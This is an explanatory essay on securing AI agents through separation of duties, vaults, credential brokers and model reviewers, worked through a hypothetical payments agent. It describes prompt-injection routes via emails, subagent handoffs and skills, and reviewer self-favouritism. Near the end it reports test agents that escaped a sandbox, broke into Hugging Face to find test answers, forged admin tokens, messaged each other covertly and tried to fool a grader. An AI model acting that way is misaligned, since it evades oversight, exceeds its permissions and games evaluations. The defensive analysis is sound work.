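A reviewer can also favor an agent's work because it resembles the reviewer's own. The clearest evidence on approvals comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the research program MATS. They asked ten models to rate the same action in two contexts. In one, the action appeared in a new conversation as something a user had submitted. In the other, the model had just produced the action itself, and rated it either in the same response or when asked in a follow-up question.

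Models often rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions were their own. In one test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in code comments and kept only the cases where the model had followed them. The model was up to five times as likely to approve its insecure code when it rated the code as a follow-up to writing it. In a simulation with confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just caused the leak.

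The researchers also measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 when the model rated code in a new conversation, but 0.89 when it rated code in the same response that produced it. When the researchers applied the same rating method to code from another model, the score stayed at 0.99. A company that tests its reviewer on a stock set of examples would therefore miss the problem, which would show up only in a test on the agent's own proposals.

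The bias depended mainly on where the code appeared in the conversation, and telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. A simple remedy is therefore to send the action to the reviewer in a new context. Auto mode's classifier runs separately from the agent and doesn't receive its explanations, so it should avoid most of this bias, but the separation doesn't prevent errors that come from similar training.

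Models also favor answers from related models, though less strongly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families of open-weight models (which anyone can download) compare pairs of answers in 9,312 trials, with no model judging its own. To separate favoritism from quality, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Accounting for human ratings of the answers didn't shrink the effect. Much of it seems to come from familiarity, because judges tended to prefer text that was more predictable to them.

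In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favoring their own model family. The preference probably depends on the task and on how clear the grading criteria are. A bias of a few points matters when two answers are nearly equal, but it seems unlikely to make a reviewer approve an obviously fraudulent payment.

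### How agents approve one another

The separation can also disappear when a company uses several agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among other agents, called subagents. Each subagent receives its instructions where a user's request would normally go.

Suppose the payments agent works this way, with auto mode reviewing its actions:

1. A mail subagent reads the fraudulent email and reports to the orchestrator that the supplier has a new account.
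2. The orchestrator tells a payment subagent to send €4,200 to that account.
3. The payment subagent requests the payment, and the reviewer checks whether the user asked for it.
4. The "user message" it finds is the orchestrator's instruction, which names the account and the amount. The payment looks fully authorized.

No person ever mentioned that account. The orchestrator made a stranger's claim look like a user's order, so a reviewer that judges actions by the user's words has lost its main evidence. Anthropic warns of a related problem with reports like the mail subagent's, which an orchestrator may trust more than a raw email because they came from "us", even though an attacker may have shaped their contents.

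Auto mode therefore checks both ends of a handoff. When an agent delegates a task, the classifier reviews the instruction while it can still tell that the instruction came from the agent and compare it with what the real user said, and it can refuse the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case something the subagent read hijacked it. This second check can only add a warning to the results, and the orchestrator decides what to do about it.

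These checks address the right problem, but the reviews aren't independent, because the same classifier, with the same restricted view, judges the delegation, the subagent's actions and its return. If the classifier wrongly concludes at delegation that "pay this week's invoices" covers the new account, the later reviews start from an instruction that seems to confirm its mistake. The warning on return may come after the money has gone. Anthropic didn't report separate error rates for the handoff checks when it introduced them.

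The company can reduce the problem by giving every reviewer the original user's request, labeled as such, and treating all messages between agents as unapproved claims. In the smallest-set test, any agents that can give each other orders should count as one component unless something outside them checks those orders. Otherwise the company could list an orchestrator, a payment agent and an "approval agent" as three parties when an attacker needs to deceive only one.

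### What each remedy leaves shared

If the reviewer is a different model, it no longer shares the agent's weights. The evidence supports this, particularly Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison, but it also suggests that changing vendors adds little once the models differ. Both models may still have similar training data and read the same email. Using a different vendor does protect against a faulty update to one company's models.

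The reviewer with the lowest overall miss rate isn't always the best choice. With the illustrative figures, a reviewer that misses 17% of harmful payments at a correlation of 0.2 lets through 2.5% of attacks. One that misses 25%, but independently of the agent, lets through 1.25%. The company can compare real candidates by giving each one the proposals its agent made when test attacks fooled it. This takes many attacks, because if a reviewer misses 10 of 20 such proposals, its true miss rate on them could still be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

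How the system combines the verdicts also matters. In a majority vote, two reviewers with the same blind spot can overrule the one that is right, as happened with Colombian law. If each reviewer has a veto, an extra one can only reduce the number of harmful payments that get through. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system built on this idea, which ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. However, vetoes lead to more false alarms, since every reviewer adds its own.

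For the payments agent, changing what the reviewer reads is probably more effective than changing the reviewer's model. If the reviewer reads the order and the supplier record instead of the email, the criminal can't address it directly. This works only if the agent can't edit the supplier record.

A policy gate is more independent of the agent, because persuasive wording doesn't affect its decisions. But it still shares the lists it consults, the host and the administrator with the agent, and it depends on whoever wrote its rules. If the agent's model also writes the rules, as in Progent's banking test, the agent and the gate can again share a misunderstanding.

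A person shares no weights with the agent, but is the most independent reviewer of a change of bank details only after phoning the supplier. An employee who only reads the agent's summary on the approval screen has the same information as the agent, and one who received the same fraudulent email may already have believed it. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee had been deceived before Claude read the prompt. Anthropic concluded that only fixed limits would have stopped that theft, by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach and blocking the upload regardless of who asked for it.

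## Ways around the separation, and attacks on the vault itself

The third premise in the argument for splitting the agent is that every route to the harm passes through the reviewer and the vault. This premise fails if somebody leaves another route open, if an attacker breaks into the vault or the broker, or if somebody changes the rules. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the credentials file that Claude sent to an outsider was an ordinary file on the employee's computer. A vault elsewhere in the company would have made no difference, because the agent didn't need it to get the file.

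### Routes that bypass the vault

Most open routes around the vault are credentials left outside it. Suppose the company moves its bank token into a vault, but a developer who once tested the bank connection left a copy in a settings file on the agent's machine. The bank will still accept that copy. NVIDIA's AI Red Team found tokens in code repositories, settings files, command histories and environment variables on the machines of agents it attacked. Command-line tools are often the cause, because many save the user's login in a predictable place on disk. The company should search the agent's environment for secrets and revoke any it finds, because deleting the file would leave any undiscovered copies working.

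In his interview with Help Net Security, Thakker calls a refresh token kept next to a short-lived one "a long-lived secret by another name". He would also tie each token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy won't work elsewhere. He warns against running the vault on the agent's own machine, because an attacker who takes over that machine also gets the vault.

An agent can sometimes obtain credentials even when none are stored on its machine. Cloud providers run a metadata service at an internal address, where programs on a rented machine can get temporary credentials for that machine. This saves developers from storing a key, but the agent's code also runs on the machine and can request the same credentials. The company should block the agent's code from reaching that address and give the machine very few permissions.

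File and network limits can have gaps too. A shortcut inside an approved folder may point to a file outside it, so Anthropic recommends finding where a shortcut leads before checking whether the agent may open it. Thakker finds that network allowlists often fail because companies, to allow software installation, approve public sites where anyone can publish a package. He recommends an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of approved packages. However, a mirror that fetches files from the internet on request is itself a network connection. OpenAI's agents used one to reach the internet in 2026, so a mirror needs limits as strict as a firewall's.

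### Secrets that come back in a tool's output

A vault no longer keeps a secret from the model once a tool prints it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often this happens with agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace, then used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates.

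They then ran each candidate with Claude Code in a sandbox containing fake credentials. Each fake credential had its own marker, so they could trace a leak to the skill that caused it. They ran each skill three times on its normal job and three more times with an injected instruction in the material it read. Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed that 520 leaked credentials, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of these to be malicious and 437 careless.

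Of the 437 carelessly written skills, 352 (80.5%) exposed credentials through logs, debugging messages or similar output. Typically, a developer adds a line that prints a token to check that the login works, then forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program the token appears on the developer's screen, but an agent's harness captures the output and puts it in the model's context, where anyone who can steer the conversation can ask for it. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token.

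The 80.5% is a share of the careless skills, and about 2.1% of the whole sample had this fault. A company that installed 20 skills at random would have roughly a one-in-three chance of getting at least one with the fault. The true rate could be higher, because the code analysis couldn't follow secrets copied from one variable to another. It could also differ on other marketplaces. Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal use, which seems too high, because by their own classification only 283 did so in at least two of the three ordinary runs.

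Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove anything that looks like a credential from a tool's output before the model reads it. This should work for keys in a known format but could miss an ordinary password. It is safer for the broker to attach the secret outside the sandbox, so that the script never has it. Filtering network traffic doesn't prevent this kind of leak, since the secret can leave in the agent's replies. NVIDIA's testers obtained credentials through the chat window even where network limits stopped them from sending the data out directly.

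Some skills had secrets written into their code. After developers removed the secrets, more than 50 independent copies of the code still contained them, which is another reason to revoke a leaked secret as well as delete it.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Claude Code asks the user whether to trust a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a folder's contents take effect before the user had answered.

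In the simplest case, an attacker added a settings file to a code repository. The file defined a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. When a developer downloaded the repository to review a change and opened it in Claude Code, the attacker's command ran during start-up. The attacker didn't have to fool the model, and no reviewer was running yet. The attack illustrates why Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation explicitly includes start-up.

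Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading a project's settings. It advises other developers to be as cautious about opening a project as about a request from the internet. But the fix still depends on the user's judgment, and someone who has just downloaded a folder to review it hasn't read its settings yet.

### Break-ins at the vault or the broker

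Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep their sales records, and at other services. According to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens.

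*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18. They exported customer data from Salesforce and searched it for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Protecting their own passwords would not have kept these organizations' data safe, because Salesloft held the tokens. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have been enough either, because the attackers also had refresh tokens.

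LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway for calls to language models. It stores a company's keys for AI providers and attaches them to requests from the company's programs. In *Security Update* (2026), its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, announced a flaw in how it checks a caller's key. The gateway inserted the caller's text directly into a database command, so a stranger could send text that changed the command. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an attacker could use this flaw to read the database, and possibly change it, gaining access to the credentials the gateway managed.

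LiteLLM had released a fix before it disclosed the flaw, but companies had little time to install it. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security firm Sysdig, which saw attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after disclosure. The attackers were looking for the tables that hold provider credentials.

The security company Check Point found another flaw, described in ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. Any user of the gateway could make it send requests containing the provider's key to a server of the user's choice. A broker that attaches each secret only to requests to its declared address doesn't have this problem.

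Hosting companies, which run other companies' software, also store large numbers of secrets. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) lists six suppliers that disclosed leaks between October 14 and 21, 2026. At one of them, Zeabur, an attacker used the company's own leaked credentials to read about 3.2 million stored settings from 321,810 accounts. Another, Railway, told every customer to replace all their stored secrets. Railway estimated that the attack exposed settings from at most about 100,000 workspaces and led to some $740,000 of unauthorized AI use, according to Under30CEO's *API Key Security Lessons From Railway's $740K AI Bill*.

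Anthropic has found that the weakest part of a system is often the part built in-house. Across its products, the standard isolation software held up, but its own proxy for approved addresses failed. A broker is often custom software too, and attackers have tested brokers far less than they have tested operating systems.

### One vault or many scattered keys

After these break-ins, a company might wonder whether to keep its secrets in one place. As an invented example, suppose it has 50 credentials. If each sits in its own settings file, each has a 4% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. If all 50 sit in a vault, there is a 1% chance in a year of a breach that exposes them all.

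| | 50 scattered keys | One vault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of keys lost per year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one leaks | 87% | 1% |
| Chance that all 50 leak | practically zero | 1% |

The vault loses fewer keys on average than scattered storage and has leaks in far fewer years, but it loses many more keys in those years. The vault is clearly better if a single leaked key could ruin the company, but scattering may be better if the company could survive losing a few keys but not all of them.

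In practice, scattered keys are less independent than the table suggests. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for download for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to the attacker. Fifty keys in fifty files on one server would all have been stolen together. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because it fixed the exact version of every component. Willison (2026) notes that the malware also collected the file that stores a vault's login token. A company that leaves this file on the agent's machine has the risks of both scattered keys and a vault.

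A vault is therefore usually the better choice for a company's own keys. The case is weaker for a supplier that holds keys for thousands of customers, because a larger store attracts more attackers. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attackers using an AI tool to search for API keys in exposed AI applications, including LiteLLM. Three measures can limit the loss if an attacker gets into the vault.

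With per-tenant isolation, a vault encrypts each customer's secrets under a different key, and the process that serves one customer can't use another customer's key. An attacker who takes over one process gets only that customer's secrets. Encryption without this division gives much less protection. Railway's customer settings were encrypted, but attackers decrypted them by exploiting a badly configured trust arrangement. A company can apply the same idea to its own agents, so that the payments agent's broker can fetch only the bank token.

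A hardware security module is a device that signs requests with a private key it never releases. An attacker who controls the broker can obtain signatures for as long as the break-in lasts, but can't keep the key for later use. This works only if the bank accepts signed requests, because a plain bearer token has to leave the vault each time the broker uses it.

Fast revocation limits how long a stolen secret is useful. On May 27, 2026, LiteLLM's team accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. An attacker used it on October 10, 136 days later, and eventually released a version of LiteLLM containing malware that stole credentials. That version was available for about two hours and was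 downloaded about 49,000 times. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload, so LiteLLM's users had only hours to react.

To revoke credentials quickly, a company needs a complete list of them. Zeabur had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach in August but missed some administrator tokens, which had no expiry date and hadn't changed since January 2024. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens in one day, 12 days after the first known misuse. A vault makes the list much easier to keep, and the company should practice replacing every credential on it.

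### Changing the rules

An administrator who can edit the policy can change it to allow a blocked action. Similarly, an agent that can edit the list of approved accounts can add an account to it. If hijacked, the agent could pay that account and then restore the list. Every check would have worked, and the approval credential would be genuine. Anyone who can also edit the log can hide the change.

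LiteLLM's malicious release in October shows that one attacker can satisfy a two-person approval rule by stealing two people's tokens. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which relays the project's own analysis, each release had needed approval from an account locked to one device. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The agent platform held a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner. The attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers, then triggered the release with one and approved it with the other.

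The new rule still required two accounts, but one stolen master key gave access to both. The old rule would probably have stopped this release, since copying a token doesn't give an attacker the device. But an attacker who controls an account that can change the rule can still weaken it, and an owner's account can often change a lot.

Software flaws can also give someone control of the rules. ITPro reports that Check Point found a LiteLLM user with read-only access could reach the administrative functions and replace an administrator's login.

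Agents usually change their own rules through files. NVIDIA points out that an agent without a command line can write to a hook or a skill file, and another program may later run what it wrote. The agent can also save an injected instruction in its memory, which loads at the start of every session. Thakker advises companies to clean everything a hijacked agent could write to, because revoking its credentials doesn't remove the instruction.

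He would keep the important limits in systems the agent can't edit, with network rules in the firewall and credential access in the identity system. The company can treat a policy change like a change to a supplier's bank details, with one person proposing it and another approving it.

A component that can waive a rule has nearly as much power as one that can rewrite it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can let a command run outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine because a fault in the machine made the product unusable, but the code the agent writes still runs inside.

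Logs need the same protection. The attackers in the Drift case deleted the query jobs they had run in Salesforce, but this didn't affect the logs, so the victims could still find out what had been taken.

### Credentials in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that the main model involved was an internal research model. The incident therefore shows what capable, persistent agents can do, but not how often a commercial agent would do it.

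According to OpenAI's technical report, many of its test and training runs shared one login for the company's internal package mirror. Agents used this login to leave each other messages, and in June they exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs in early July. The agents then found other flaws in the mirror and reached the internet through it, so the July escape depended more on software flaws than on a stolen password.

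Outside, credentials mattered much more. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Agents used such tokens and further software flaws to make Hugging Face's servers reveal production credentials stored in the servers' environment, and they got other credentials from the cloud metadata service. Within 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

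No vault at OpenAI could have protected tokens that other people had left in public. Better separation at Hugging Face might have slowed the agents, because a server that opened files from strangers also held production credentials. The unsafe payments agent had the same flaw.

According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, the agents had stolen credentials but couldn't reach Hugging Face's main production database because it accepted only connections from approved networks and addresses. The company's code repositories had network protection too, but the agents got past it with stolen credentials for the company's private network. Network restrictions are a useful second layer of protection only if the credentials for getting past them are stored separately from the credentials for the systems they protect.

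The agents also stole the key that OpenAI's mirror used to sign administrator tokens. On July 19, agents running on another model found it among files left by earlier agents and used it to sign themselves a new administrator token. A key held in a hardware security module couldn't have been copied, although agents in control of the mirror could still have had the module sign tokens for them.

During the tests, the models sometimes tried to alter their own outputs or message logs to fool the automated grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. People failed to respond properly to the alerts. A monitoring tool raised one on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the mirror, yet the cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. OpenAI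 now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

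## What separation costs and how much a task needs

Most fixes for these weaknesses add something to the system, such as a separate network, another login or a second approval. Each addition takes time and money, and some cost more than the harm they prevent.

### Waiting and false alarms

Users notice the approval prompts first. Anthropic reduced the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84% when it added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside its project folder but blocks the network by default. At that rate, a developer who used to answer 50 prompts a day would answer eight. The sandbox saves time because it replaces dozens of small decisions with one limit set in advance. The reduced supervision therefore partly offsets the burden of strict limits on what an agent can reach.

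A model reviewer saves time too. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's own site, that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of proposed code changes. With manual approval, it would have waited at the first prompt until he woke up.

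False alarms add up over a session. Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, so if the blocks are independent, a session of 25 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 500 calls has an 87% chance. Gusto, a business-software company, found a denial in roughly 10% of one team's session transcripts. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but the figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones, and in sessions of about 25 calls, false alarms alone could produce it.

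A false alarm delays the work by a few seconds if the agent finds another route, but if it stops an unattended agent, the company may lose the whole night's work. Stricter designs can also block far more than auto mode does. Jing's full system, for example, refused 11.1% of normal tasks.

### Upkeep, failures and blind spots

Someone has to write the rules and keep them current. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that managing permissions used to mean curating lists of approved commands by hand, and that the system would then reject combinations of them. A Nuro engineer had started building his own reviewer, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack, but he dropped it when auto mode came out. Buying a reviewer saves that work, but the company still has to maintain its own supplier record,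 spending limits and connectors.

Isolating tools can also break them. Claude Cowork originally ran local tool servers inside its virtual machine. Updates to the machine caused problems with the software those servers depended on, and some tools had to run outside because they needed a database on the user's computer. Anthropic moved the servers out of the virtual machine and left administrators to decide which ones to allow.

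Each extra part is another thing that can fail. Suppose the payments agent needs five services for every payment (the harness, reviewer, broker, vault and log), and each one works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all five are available about 99.5% of the time, which leaves about 44 hours a year without payments, compared with about nine for a single service. The company could let payments through when the reviewer is down, but then an attacker could avoid review by crashing the reviewer.

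When Cowork's main loop ran inside a virtual machine, a failed start-up made the product unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine and says this had little effect on security.

With Managed Agents, however, more separation made the service faster. The median wait for the start of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. Previously, every session waited for a container to start and copy the code repository, even if it never used the sandbox. Anthropic now creates a container only when Claude requests one.

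This saving came from postponing the set-up, not from hiding the credentials. A session that needs a container still has to wait for it later, and Anthropic gives no figures for how long whole tasks take. Separation tends to improve reliability when the system can restart a failed part, as Managed Agents can, or run without it for a while, but it tends to reduce reliability when every part has to work at once.

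Isolation can also hide an agent from a company's security team. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. When customers' security teams asked why they couldn't see inside, Anthropic had to explain that the isolation that contained Claude also blocked their monitoring. Administrators can now export event logs from Cowork, but only after the fact, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

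A broker partly makes up for this because it can record every call to the bank as it happens, though not what the agent's code did in the sandbox before the call.

### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost if it prevents more loss, on average, than it causes in expense and delay:

**p × c × L > r + f × b**

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that the review catches, and L is the loss from one that gets through. On the other side, r is the cost of a review, f is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and b is the cost of each false block. (Strictly, f applies only to the harmless actions, but when p is tiny this makes almost no difference.)

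Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. The reviewer catches 83% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as auto mode did in Anthropic's tests. The example also uses invented costs of $0.01 per review and $5 per false block. Reviews and false blocks then cost an average of $0.01 + 0.4% × $5 = $0.03 per action, regardless of how large a loss a harmful action could cause.

| Loss from a harmful action | Average loss prevented per action | Cost per action |
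|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.004 | $0.03 |
| $361 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| $20,000 | $1.66 | $0.03 |

With these numbers, the review pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds about $361. False blocks account for two-thirds of its cost, so a more accurate model would save more than a cheaper one.

Nobody knows p exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. For a $20,000 loss, the review is worth its cost if more than about one action in 550,000 is harmful, which is easy to argue for an agent that reads strangers' email. For a $50 loss, more than about one in 1,400 would have to be harmful.

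A company can also use the rule to choose between reviewers. Auto mode's quick filter, used alone, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. Compared with the full two-stage review, it catches another 10.4% of harmful actions but adds about $0.41 per action in false blocks. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, using the filter alone saves money only when a harmful action would cost more than about $39,000. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold drops to about $3,900, roughly the size of an ordinary invoice.

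A company with several layers of protection should apply the rule to each layer in turn, counting only the harm that the earlier layers don't prevent. It should also measure c on proposals that have fooled the agent.

### Rare and irreversible losses

Averages are a poor guide to losses that a company can't survive. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20,000 and a 1 in 100 million chance of losing $200 million both average out to a loss of $2 per action. A company can absorb many $20,000 losses, but a single $200 million loss could bankrupt it.

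The chance of a rare loss is also nearly impossible to measure. After a run of harmless actions, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of harm is below about three divided by the number of actions. To show that fewer than one action in 10 million is harmful, a company would need 30 million harmless actions in a row. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need 82 years, and its model would change many times before then.

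Attackers make p even harder to estimate because they adapt to the rule. If the company stops reviewing payments below €50, a criminal who finds out will request repeated payments of €49. A hijacked agent may also take 20 harmful actions in a row, so the right figure for L is often the loss from the whole incident.

L depends on whether a company can undo a mistake. If it can, L is only the cost of noticing and repairing the mistake, so making an action reversible can be cheaper than reviewing it. Otherwise, L is the full loss, some of which may fall on other people, such as customers whose records leak. A company that counts only its own costs will then review too little.

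For losses like these, a fixed limit is better than a calculation. A company that couldn't survive losing €1 million in a day can have the bank cap daily payments well below that. Anthropic similarly considers how much damage an agent could do as well as how likely damage is. It decided the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview was too great to ship the model in April 2026.

### The payments agent, by size and novelty

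For the payments agent, suppose a model review costs €0.03 per payment, including the cost of false blocks, and catches 83% of harmful payments. A phone call to the supplier costs €10 of an employee's time and catches 90% of the harmful payments the model misses. The chances below are invented. The third is higher because large payments attract more fraud, and the last is higher because requests to change bank details are a common form of fraud.

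| Payment | Chance of harm | Loss the model prevents | Further loss the call prevents | Checks that pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 to a recorded account | 1 in 10,000 | less than €0.01 | less than €0.01 | Policy gate only |
| €4,200 to a recorded account | 1 in 10,000 | €0.35 | €0.06 | Gate and model |
| €150,000 to a recorded account | 1 in 1,000 | €125 | €23 | Gate, model and call |
| New bank details, with €12,600 due before anyone notices | 1 in 50 | €209 | €39 | Gate, model and call |

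Every row includes the policy gate because a fixed rule costs almost nothing to run. If the company pays 400 invoices of €4,200 each per month, the model review costs €12 and prevents an average loss of about €139. Calling all 400 suppliers would cost €4,000 and prevent, on average, about €26 more in losses.

Novelty matters more than size in this example. The change of bank details puts less than a tenth as much money at risk as the €150,000 payment, yet it justifies a call even more clearly. The 83% is also too high for the last row, because a model given only the order and the supplier record cannot determine whether a supplier has really moved banks. If the model caught nothing, the call would prevent an average loss of €227.

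The size limits should apply to running totals as well as to single payments.

### An agent that deploys software

Suppose another agent puts new versions of a program on the company's live servers. One release in 50 has a fault, but the company can return to the previous version within ten minutes and loses only $500. An engineer's review costs $50 but catches only half the faults, so it saves an average of $5 per release. The company would do better to run automatic tests and release each version to a few servers first.

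If a release deletes part of a database, and one in 500 such releases destroys data worth $200,000, the same review prevents an average loss of $200 per release and is well worth $50. If a tested backup cut the loss to $5,000, the review would again prevent an average loss of only $5.

Publishing software for other people to install is harder to reverse than deploying a website. When an attacker released a malicious version of LiteLLM, removing it after two hours did not help people who had already downloaded it. A company that publishes packages therefore has a good reason to require a second approver for every release, even if it doesn't require one for deploying its own website.

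Vorwerck's interviews suggest that engineers already make similar distinctions. Some Nuro engineers forbid the most dangerous deletion commands. A Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on production infrastructure, and Garner's platform manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. The interviews come from a vendor's article about satisfied customers, but these exceptions are informative because the article otherwise encourages readers to use auto mode.

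The reviewer's knowledge matters as much as the action. Anthropic expects developers to understand the commands they approve but doesn't expect this of Cowork's users, who are mostly office workers. In the formula, a person who can't read the command has a c close to zero, so the approval prompt adds delay and almost no protection. Anthropic advises setting a fixed boundary instead in that case. An accounts employee can judge an invoice, but a change to the broker's connector should go to someone who understands the connector.

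### What current guidance requires

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has produced the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of testable requirements. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. OWASP says most systems in live use should aim for at least Level 2, and the payments agent would be one of them.

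The requirement closest to separation of duties covers access control. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a commentary on the draft, says that application logic must enforce access control and the model must never do so, and calls this non-negotiable. OWASP's *Excessive Agency* (2025) had similarly advised developers to put authorization in the systems an agent calls instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

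A model reviewer can still be used under this requirement if its only power is to refuse actions that the fixed rules allow, as in the payments agent. Giving access to the bank on a model's approval alone would probably fail the requirement.

OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, from the draft, also calls for approval of high-impact actions, including deployments, deletions, financial actions and notifications. Each approval should cover the exact parameters and expire quickly, much like an approval credential. Beard's summary for the consultancy LRQA, *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, confirms that the final version includes human approval for high-impact actions. The inventory gives no amounts, so the company has to decide which payments count as high-impact. The break-even rule is one way to decide.

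Microsoft is more cautious about adding parts. Its December 2025 guidance on adopting AI agents recommends starting with several agents only for specific reasons, such as crossing a security or compliance boundary. In its financial example, one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. Microsoft's *Start light, scale intentionally* also recommends the lightest architecture that fits the job.

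This is sensible advice on cost, but a second agent adds little protection against fraud if it uses the same model and reads the same email as the first.

The best-known two-person rule comes from banking, where one employee enters a payment and another releases it. Business customers usually set this up with their bank as an internal control. The EU regulation on payment authentication links an approval to a payment more strictly, but one person can supply both authentication factors. NIST's dual authorization control requires two approvals, though it isn't specific to banking. In Open Security Architecture's copy of the control, the organization chooses which commands and actions need them.

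| Guidance | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's AISVS | Access decisions outside the model, approval of high-impact actions | No, unless a contract requires it |
| Microsoft's agent guidance | Separate agents at security and compliance boundaries | No |
| NIST's dual authorization | Two approvals for actions the organization chooses | NIST's catalogue binds US federal agencies, but others may choose to use it |
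| Two-person release of business payments | One employee enters, another releases | Usually only through company policy or an agreement with the bank |
| EU payment authentication rules | Two factors, with approval tied to amount and payee | Yes, for banks and other payment providers, with exemptions |

OWASP suggests that buyers evaluate AI vendors against specific requirements, which a buyer can also write into the contract. The company with the payments agent could ask the supplier of its broker to show that nothing the model writes can override the access rules, then test the claim on a bank account that holds €10.
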